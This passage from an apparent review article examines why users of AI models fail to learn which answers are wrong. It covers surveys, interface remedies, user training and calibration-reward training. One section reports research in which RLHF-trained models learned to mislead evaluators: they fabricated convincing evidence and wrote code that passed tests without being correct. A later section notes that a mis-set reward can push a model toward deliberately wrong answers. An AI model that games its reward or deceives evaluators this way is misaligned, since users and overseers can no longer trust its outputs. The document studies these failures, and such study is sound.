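| Failures of any kind | 64 | 24 |
| Failures the user visibly reacted to | 38 | 3 |
| Failures with no visible reaction | 14 | 21 |

Potts and Sudhof's results don't establish that people learn to catch errors as they gain experience. The skill rating came from the same conversations, and it went up when people questioned or refined an answer and down when they accepted one passively, so people who objected more were bound to look more skilled. Potts and Sudhof also didn't follow individual users over time. The share of conversations with highly skilled users stayed low and steady across the 27 months, so there is no sign of widespread learning, although newcomers may have replaced people who had improved.

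Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to the question of style because it looks at what people do when an answer appears finished. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like a document, an app or code. Users in these conversations gave more instructions and were 15 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

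A polished appearance may have discouraged questions, but Anthropic offers two other explanations that fit the figures equally well. Factual precision may matter less to people designing a web page than to people asking about the law, and people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people the same content in finished and unfinished form.

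### What people say about checking

Two American surveys from May 2025 show that most people know AI makes mistakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of 1,000 users said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, although a third of those said it happened rarely. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 adults said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

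This awareness doesn't have to come from using the systems. After Kelley and colleagues controlled for familiarity with the technology and attitudes to it, users were no more likely than non-users to say that it often makes mistakes. People who called themselves very familiar with it were more likely to say so, but they may have read about errors rather than found them themselves. A general belief that AI makes mistakes also has limited use for the payroll clerk, who needs to know that the mistakes are mostly about cross-border staff.

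The share of people who say they always check depends heavily on the survey. When Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 people about seven specific ways of checking, only 14 people said they always did. Kelley and colleagues had 890 people describe their habits in their own words, and 13% said they always check. Two other surveys found 15% and 17% overall but disagree about daily users. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 34% of daily users always check, which suggests that they are more careful than other users. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports 14%, which suggests that they are slightly less careful.

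Several surveys link trust to less checking. In Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, 29% of users said they don't check AI's work because they trust it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

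These are correlations, and trust and checking probably affect each other. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked answers at first and stopped as their trust grew. Others started checking everything after the AI gave them references that didn't exist. Both groups learned from experience, but those who stopped checking made it harder for themselves to find out if their trust is misplaced.

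About 11% of the people who described their habits said they check an answer when it looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they know. A confident style could be especially harmful to these users, because they decide whether to check based on how the answer looks. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit lets subtle errors through, although they didn't ask about tone.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, and their comments support both sides of the debate about confidence. One said if the AI reported high confidence, she would assume it had already verified the answer and she wouldn't need to. Another said a wrong answer marked high confidence would make him "very mad", and he would probably stop using AI. These were reactions to imagined situations, and people don't always behave as they predict.

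Surveys like these can't isolate the effect of style because they ask about AI in general. A person who rarely checks answers may use a more accurate system than other people, or may use AI mainly for entertainment, as some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents did. Checking less also doesn't always mean relying more. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that among 63 people who had asked chatbots about health, 19% had cross-checked the information and 48% had followed the advice. Both figures were lower than for search engines and health websites.

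### Which uses reveal their errors

How much people can learn about a system's errors also depends on what they use it for. The table sorts some common uses roughly by how soon errors become apparent.

| Use | When the user finds out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often within seconds, when the program fails | Code that runs but gives a wrong result |
| Planning a driver's shifts | The same day | Whether the forecast was poor or the day was unusual |
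| Drafting a court filing | Weeks later, if a judge or opponent looks up the citations | Errors that nobody looks up |
| Medical advice | Days to years later | Whether the patient would have recovered anyway |
| Financial advice | Often years later | What another choice would have earned |
| Questions about history or research | Usually never | Almost any plausible error |
| Personal advice | Usually never | How the other choice would have turned out |

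A confident presentation can't stop faulty code from crashing, so style has little chance to hide this kind of error. Potts and Sudhof's study of invisible failures found that visible reactions were most strongly associated with software development. They suggest this is because the work is easy to verify and many of the users are experts who readily talk back. The logs don't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that novices would catch as many errors.

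A lawyer's opponents have a reason to look for mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. The database includes only errors that someone eventually caught, so the total doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. The cases show that people repeatedly miss invented material even when checking it is part of their job.

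Medical and financial results arrive late and are hard to interpret. If someone's headache goes away after they follow an assistant's advice, they credit the advice even if it made no difference. People seem to know they need help with such questions. Warren and colleagues asked survey respondents when it would be important to know that an AI wasn't confident, and 79% chose health, 77% legal matters and 72% financial planning. Only 58% chose relationship and family advice, although its errors are at least as hard to discover.

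Users often have only their own knowledge to check an AI's answers to historical questions or its summaries of research. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary said that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study hadn't measured memory. Illingworth noticed only because he had written the paper, and he thought the confident tone and exact figure made the claim look checked. A single anecdote can't show how common this is or whether a hedged summary would have fooled fewer people. Most readers of such a summary would be like the students in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback and relied on good and bad advisors alike.

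Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people are warier of topics where errors stay hidden. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared a risky topic with a safer one. There is some reason to expect that people aren't warier, because trust partly carried over from one task to the next in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. A programmer who watches an assistant's code run correctly all week may therefore trust its answer about a pension more than she should, and might not discover an error for decades.

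## Interface changes and user training that might restore learning

Someone who gets a wrong answer about a pension may not find out for decades, so waiting for the outcome is a poor way to learn about a system's errors. Designers can instead change what appears beside an answer, and employers can train people before they start using a system. These remedies might help users notice an error, get them to check more answers, or correct their view of the system directly.

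Researchers have tried all three, mostly testing whether people accept fewer wrong answers and whether they also accept fewer right ones. Only one of the experiments below varied how confident the AI seemed, using percentages. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about whether a remedy would undo the effect of an authoritative style.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A language model's internal probabilities contain information about which answers to doubt, but users don't normally see them. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, displayed these probabilities as colours. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, using an AI search tool built on GPT-3, a very old model. The better car had more cargo space for its length. For one group, the tool marked a measurement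 in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text.

The tool was usually right about the first two pairs of cars and often wrong about the third. On the third pair, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those with red and green marks and 53% of those with red marks only. All three groups did about equally well on the first two pairs, so the marks don't seem to have reduced accuracy much there. People took somewhat longer with the marks because they asked more questions.

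Of the people who saw plain text, 19 began each of the last two tasks by asking the tool to compare the cars directly. Only two of them asked a useful follow-up question, and all 19 got the third pair wrong. Among people who saw coloured marks and began the same way, 5 out of 24 asked a useful follow-up on the second pair, and 15 out of 31 did on the third. So about half still asked nothing more on the third pair, even though the answer was likely to contain red marks.

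The researchers had made conditions favourable. They gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure. The wrong figures also tended to be ones in which the model had low confidence. If the payroll clerk's assistant gave a wrong tax rate with high confidence, the same system would mark it in green, and the clerk might be even less likely to check it.

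In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers did not select answers for which the model's uncertainty was accurate. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. The table gives model estimates.

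| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 83% |
| The whole answer | 55% | 77% |
| Each reasoning step | 52% | 82% |
| Each word | 57% | 89% |

No display reliably improved people's accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall, with no reliable sign that the effect depended on whether the AI was right.

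People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked the AI's answers less often than people who saw no uncertainty. They opened the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. But they searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), while people who saw no uncertainty showed no reliable difference.

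The quality of the uncertainty estimates probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. But the tasks also differed. Someone comparing two cars needs only four measurements, and a red mark on one of them is hard to misread, whereas someone reading a paragraph about an infection will find it much less obvious what to do about an adjective marked in pink.

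### Showing answers that disagree

A system can also reveal uncertainty without scores by answering the same question several times. In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 people answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, when all the passages they saw agreed, 18 out of 19 switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and 36 out of 38 switched from a wrong answer to its right one. When three passages conflicted, 11 out of 16 followed a wrong majority and 27 out of 38 followed a right one. Conflict therefore reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 26 percentage points and of right answers by 24, so people followed the AI less but were hardly better at judging when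 to follow it.

Conflict between passages seemed to make some people read more carefully. Lee and colleagues found that people who read two conflicting passages understood the material better, after adjusting for how many passages were right and which came first. There was no reliable benefit with three passages. People also judged the AI less capable when its passages disagreed, which is a reasonable inference.

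Some participants resolved the conflict by choosing the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. If the clerk did this, she might choose a polished wrong answer over a clumsy right one, so the authoritative style could mislead her again when she compares passages. The method also depends on the model making different mistakes each time. If it misreads a tax treaty the same way on every attempt, all three passages will agree, and almost everyone in this experiment trusted passages that agreed.

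### Giving people something to check

Sources let users check whether an answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

| Answer came with | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
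|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 67% |
| Sources only | 68% | 73% |
| Explanation only | 83% | 78% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 80% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers and slightly increased acceptance of right ones, and few other remedies have done both. The last two rows are closest to ordinary use, because chat assistants nearly always explain their answers. In those rows, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 6 points.

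Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. After opening a source, people were wrong in nearly two thirds of these cases, although the links were real and mostly led to accurate information.

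Citations also help make an assistant sound like an expert, as Ibrahim and colleagues noted. Some of Theta's users said that links made an answer seem more credible. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might therefore increase overreliance. A link to the tax authority's website helps the clerk if she opens it and finds the rule, but if she only notices the link, it may just make the answer seem more authoritative.

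Some explanations in the same experiment contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions occurred naturally in three of the twelve wrong explanations and in none of the right ones, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. The experiment also could not measure how many right answers people would reject because of a careless contradiction.

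An interface could search for contradictions and highlight them, as Kim and colleagues suggest. That might help with errors visible in the text, but it wouldn't help with an answer that is consistent but based on the wrong tax treaty.

### Reminders, highlights and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They gave their own answer, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers picked good and bad advice at random.

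One group got plain advice. The second got advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it. The third saw doubtful words highlighted, and the fourth got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers only the logic questions on which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
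|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 58% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting prevented the most mistakes, but people also seemed to make less use of good advice, though this could be due to chance. The reminder did better on balance. Bo and colleagues divided how often people accepted right answers by how often they accepted wrong ones, and this ratio rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the reminder (p = 0.04).

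A sentence at the bottom of an answer would be easy to add, but the evidence that it helps is thin. It comes from one of twelve comparisons of that ratio, and a single p-value of 0.04 among twelve could easily be luck. None of the remedies reliably improved the ratio for the jars, where leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. Some people apparently ignored the advice rather than do the arithmetic.

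Participants weren't supposed to look anything up, so if the reminder worked, it did so by making them think again. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, while the clerk would see it five or six times a day.

### Warnings to people who can't find the flaw

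Warning users about AI errors is of limited use if they can't tell what is wrong. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to judge AI-generated analyses of marketing data. The participants read plain-language explanations of the code. They were repeatedly warned that the AI often makes mistakes and explicitly asked to find some. The participants also had incentives, according to Shi and DiFranzo (2026) in *His Name, Their Judgment*. They still often missed critical flaws, including many that required no technical knowledge to notice.

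The professionals might have missed even more without the warnings, so this doesn't prove that warnings do nothing. But they were working in their own field, knew there were probably mistakes to find, and had been asked to look, which is more help than an ordinary user has. Virk and Liu made some changes that helped, though people often still struggled to reason through the AI's steps and the alternatives to them.

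The wording of a warning may not matter much either. Shi and DiFranzo cite three experiments by Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) in which the type of disclaimer had no consistent effect on how credible people found AI-written science texts.

### Questions that made people less careful

Designers increasingly have assistants ask users what they want before answering, mainly to produce better answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), these clarifying questions made users less involved and less alert, contrary to what one might expect.

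The 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Each task had a list of firm requirements. One of the assistant's three responses met all of them, and the other two each broke one. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant took their answers into account.

People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed responses without changes, compared with 39% among those who hadn't. They also accepted more of the correct responses (76% against 61%). They spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds against 81, and reported less need to double-check. The two groups' ratings of trust in the assistant hardly differed.

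Some of this extra acceptance was justified, because the responses fitted people's preferences better. But people were more likely to accept an error in an aspect of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in one it hadn't mentioned (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it and used the reply. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, follow their answer, and then recommend a part that arrives after the deadline.

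At the end, participants also said whether they had noticed each mistake. They had accepted the flawed paragraph 92% of the time when they said they had noticed nothing, 90% when they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 24% when they had noticed the specific problem. A remedy that only makes people vaguely uneasy may therefore change very little. They need to know what is wrong, or at least where to look.

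The mistakes were relatively easy to find because anyone could compare the response with the list of requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's source. The clerk's problem is closer to finding the factual error.

### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

The remedies so far mostly address one answer at a time. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead tried to correct people's view of the whole system before they relied on it, which makes theirs the closest of these experiments to user training.

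Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Everyone practised on ten photographs and then did 30 more without feedback.

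In the first experiment, 126 people practised without any help. In the second, another 126 first read a message saying whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During practice they learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy. At 70% accuracy, three of the AI's ten practice answers would have been wrong, so they also saw some of its errors.

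The help taught people about the AI. Among those with the overconfident AI, 74% of people who had help recognised it as overconfident, compared with 26% of those who had none. The next table shows how they responded to the AI's advice on the 30 later photographs. The misuse rate measures how often people followed wrong advice, and the disuse rate measures how often they rejected right advice.

| AI | Help during practice | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from advice |
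|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Overconfident | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Underconfident | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Well calibrated | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |

With the overconfident AI, people who had help followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve. People with the well-calibrated AI gained more from its advice, with or without help.

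People only needed to take about 10 points off each of the overconfident AI's percentages. Instead, they came to trust its predictions less, with average ratings falling from 5.2 to 4.4, even though its accuracy was the same. The message may have encouraged this by giving the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took 20 points off an answer given with 80% confidence would get 60%, below the 65% that people achieved without AI. But participants also saw the AI's true accuracy at the end of practice, so the example probably isn't the whole explanation.

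People using the underconfident AI were told, in effect, that it was better than it sounded, and 76% of them understood that it was underconfident. Yet they trusted its predictions less than people who got no help (4.4 against 5.0), and their use of its advice wasn't reliably higher. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI socially, so overconfidence seems arrogant and underconfidence seems like a lack of skill. People seem to have taken miscalibrated confidence, in either direction, as a sign that the AI's answers were faulty.

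The comparison has two weaknesses. People with and without help took part in separate experiments, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two groups were alike. The help also combined a message with feedback, so we can't tell whether people learned more from hearing about the AI's failures or from experiencing them. Leong and Zaki's second experiment suggests that correcting expectations in advance can help people learn, since it removed the optimism that had kept people betting on a poor advisor.

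The photographs also covered a single topic, so practice could teach people only how good the AI was overall. Useful training for the clerk would also have to show her which topics the assistant gets wrong. Her employer could show her ten answers about ordinary salaries and ten about cross-border staff, with the correct answers beside them. She would see at once that nearly all the mistakes were about cross-border staff. A general warning that the assistant is overconfident might make her doubt its answers on both topics.

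### When losing good advice costs more than it saves

Many of these remedies reduce overreliance by making people accept less advice of every kind. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, x the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, and y the drop in acceptance of right ones. The remedy prevents more mistakes than it causes if

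e × x > (1 − e) × y

which is the same as e > y ÷ (x + y). If the remedy raises both rates of acceptance, the condition is reversed, and it helps only below that error rate. This counts a wrong answer accepted and a right answer rejected as equally bad.

| Remedy | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in right answers accepted | Prevents more mistakes than it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting passages (Lee and colleagues) | −26 points | −24 points | If over 48% are wrong |
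| Highlighted words, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | −18 | −14 | If over 44% are wrong |
| Final answer left out, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | −19 | −8 | If over 30% are wrong |
| Reminder, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | −12 | +5 | At any error rate |
| Sources without explanation (Kim and colleagues) | −10 | +6 | At any error rate |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | +13 | +15 | If under 54% are wrong |

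These figures are rough because several of the changes could be due to chance. For the first four rows, the relevant error rate is the one among answers the user disagrees with, which may be higher or lower than the rate for all answers.

Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong about half the time so that researchers could study both kinds of mistake equally well. This makes any remedy that increases users' suspicion look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI. Suppose a user disagrees with 100 answers and only 10 of them are wrong. Highlighting would lead her to reject about 2 more wrong answers, but also about 13 more right ones. It would help overall only if accepting a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

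That might well be true in payroll. A wrong tax answer could lead to a penalty, while a clerk who doubts a right one may need only a few minutes to look up the rule. Participants in the experiments with logic questions and Nobel laureates couldn't check answers, so anyone who rejected a right one was left with their own wrong one.

It also helps to target highlighting at topics where the assistant often makes mistakes. If a third of the disputed answers about cross-border staff are wrong, highlighting on that topic is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But the designer would need to know where the assistant tends to fail, which is what the clerk is trying to learn.

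This arithmetic favors clarifying questions for any assistant that is usually right, but it doesn't account for learning. When a user accepts a flawed answer without noticing the flaw, it looks to her like another success. A remedy can therefore improve today's decisions while leaving her with a worse idea of what the assistant gets wrong.

### What remains when the help is gone

A remedy might help users do better even after it is removed, or only while it is present. With coloured marks, for example, a user might learn which kinds of figures the tool gets wrong, or she might learn only to look for the marks.

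Li and colleagues ran the only study here that removed the help before measuring its effect. Participants got no messages or feedback during the last 30 photographs, and those with the overconfident AI still followed wrong advice less often than people who had never had help. They also still rejected right advice more often, so their excessive distrust lasted too. The whole study took place in one session, with the same AI and the same kind of photograph, so it provides little evidence about whether these effects would last a week.

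In the other experiments that compared remedies, the researchers measured each remedy's effect while it was still in place. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants had only one pair of cars on which the tool tended to be wrong, so there was no later error to test them on. Participants who saw coloured marks caught more errors, but they rated the tool's reliability about as highly as those who didn't (3.8 or 4.0 out of 5, against 4.1), so there was no clear sign that they had changed their minds about the tool.

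A remedy's effects can also fade while people are still using it, as happened to the early rise in trust among drivers who saw earnings as ranges. To find out whether a remedy teaches people anything, researchers would have to give it to some users for a few weeks, remove it, and then test everyone on new answers with new mistakes. They would have to run the experiment with both a plain assistant and a confident one to find out whether the remedy makes up for an authoritative style.

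## Training models to sound only as sure as they should

Developers can change the wording of a model's answers by training it differently, whereas a warning or a coloured mark leaves the wording as it was. One common training method may be part of the reason assistants sound so sure.

### How raters' choices can reward a confident tone

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

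Training on human ratings can make a model sound more confident without anyone intending it. If raters miss mistakes in assertive answers, they will sometimes prefer an assertive wrong answer to a cautious right one, and the reward model will learn that preference. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters also mark answers down for admitting uncertainty, but it is an essay and doesn't measure the effect.

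In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters miss more mistakes in assertive text. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or authoritatively, and had crowdworkers mark the errors. They also checked a sample of about 50 to 60 answers in each style themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Style | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
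|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if all the crowdworkers' objections were correct, they caught only about 9% of the errors in authoritative answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The samples are small, and Hosking and colleagues concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also contained fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

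Other crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality, and these ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). The evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality, but the two models also differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that answers can improve without sounding more certain.

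In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined the trained model that this process produces. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
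| Questions about a text | Predicted approval from people judging similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. In the first row, evaluators' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the simple model of noticing and updating, the share of errors noticed would fall from 59% to 35%. If 40% of answers were wrong, a user's estimate of the system's accuracy would then settle at 86% instead of 76%, while the true accuracy would be 60%.

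Tone can't explain all of this, since a program has no tone. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to run. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

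Both studies used models that are now very old, so they show how the problem can arise but not how large it is today. In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but misleading language also increased. Part of that increase was in weasel words, which are vague rather than assertive. Preference training therefore seems to favour whatever pleases evaluators, not only certainty.

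### How sure models were in 2026, and how often they were right

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, but it also raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13 points. Instruction tuning involves more than preference training, so raters may not be responsible for the whole increase. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not the answers are right.

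They then showed each assistant a question with an answer already filled in and asked how confident it was in that answer. The answer appeared either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

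Only one of the four options could be right, so the confidence levels for all four should have added up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's replies, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

This set-up is slightly artificial, because the researchers presented every option as the assistant's reply, including ones it would never have chosen. But the bias also appeared with open-ended questions. This suggests a simple precaution for the payroll clerk. She could paste an answer into a new conversation as if it were her own and ask how likely it is to be right. The reply would probably still be overconfident, but less than it would have been in the original conversation.

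A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will give an answer to a user better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

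If this holds for commercial assistants, "I'm 90% sure" mostly means that the model was more likely to give the answer than withhold it. The clerk can already tell that from seeing the answer, so the figure gives her little new information.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got a much better result. On 99 trivia questions, the confidence stated by a DeepSeek model and by Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.956 and 0.937 on the same scale. The questions were easy, though, and the models made only nine and eight mistakes. Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent mistake by hand and found that several answers were right. A faulty answer key makes a model look overconfident, so some other measurements may be too pessimistic.

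Two results from the same study are reasons for caution. Rewording the request for a confidence rating moved the rating across an 80% cut-off for 4 to 9% of answers. When the DeepSeek model wrote short biographies, its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that Wikipedia contradicted, although only five claims were contradicted.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

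When developers train a model on questions with known answers, they commonly give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and a confident mistake costs no more than "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misjudged confidence:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts. Suppose an assistant's answer about a tax treaty has a 60% chance of being right.

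| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

For the middle row, the average is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. Overstating confidence by 30 points lowers the average score as much as understating it by 30, and the average is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. An answer with chance p of being right then scores p² on average, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

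Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a reward that balances the two parts badly can favour deliberately wrong answers. If a developer doubles the penalty, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so the model would do better to give up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in training on ordinary question sets, and proved that the Brier penalty is safe only up to the weight that Damani and colleagues gave it. They also designed safe rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and the models tended to lean the same way, so developers can partly choose which kind of mistake a model makes.

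Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63.0% right with the usual reward and 62.1% with the new one, while its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On other kinds of question, its calibration error was 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.21 with the new one.

But a model that is right 62% of the time could be well calibrated by attaching "62%" to every answer, which wouldn't help the clerk decide what to check. The model's confidence improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones, going from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69. A user would still see many mistakes stated with above-average confidence.

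*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects these rewards to the choice between answering and staying silent. Suppose a model answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold t, and earns 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half Damani and colleagues' reward. Training a model to state honest percentages therefore also teaches it when to stay silent. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this use of confidence by rewarding a model for how many questions it can answer within the user's chosen level of risk.

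These methods train models to express confidence as a number, which most users never ask for, and the prose around it can stay as assertive as before. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) raises a similar objection and instead trains models to express uncertainty in words, using a collection of hedging phrases that people had rated.

### Training with a simulated listener

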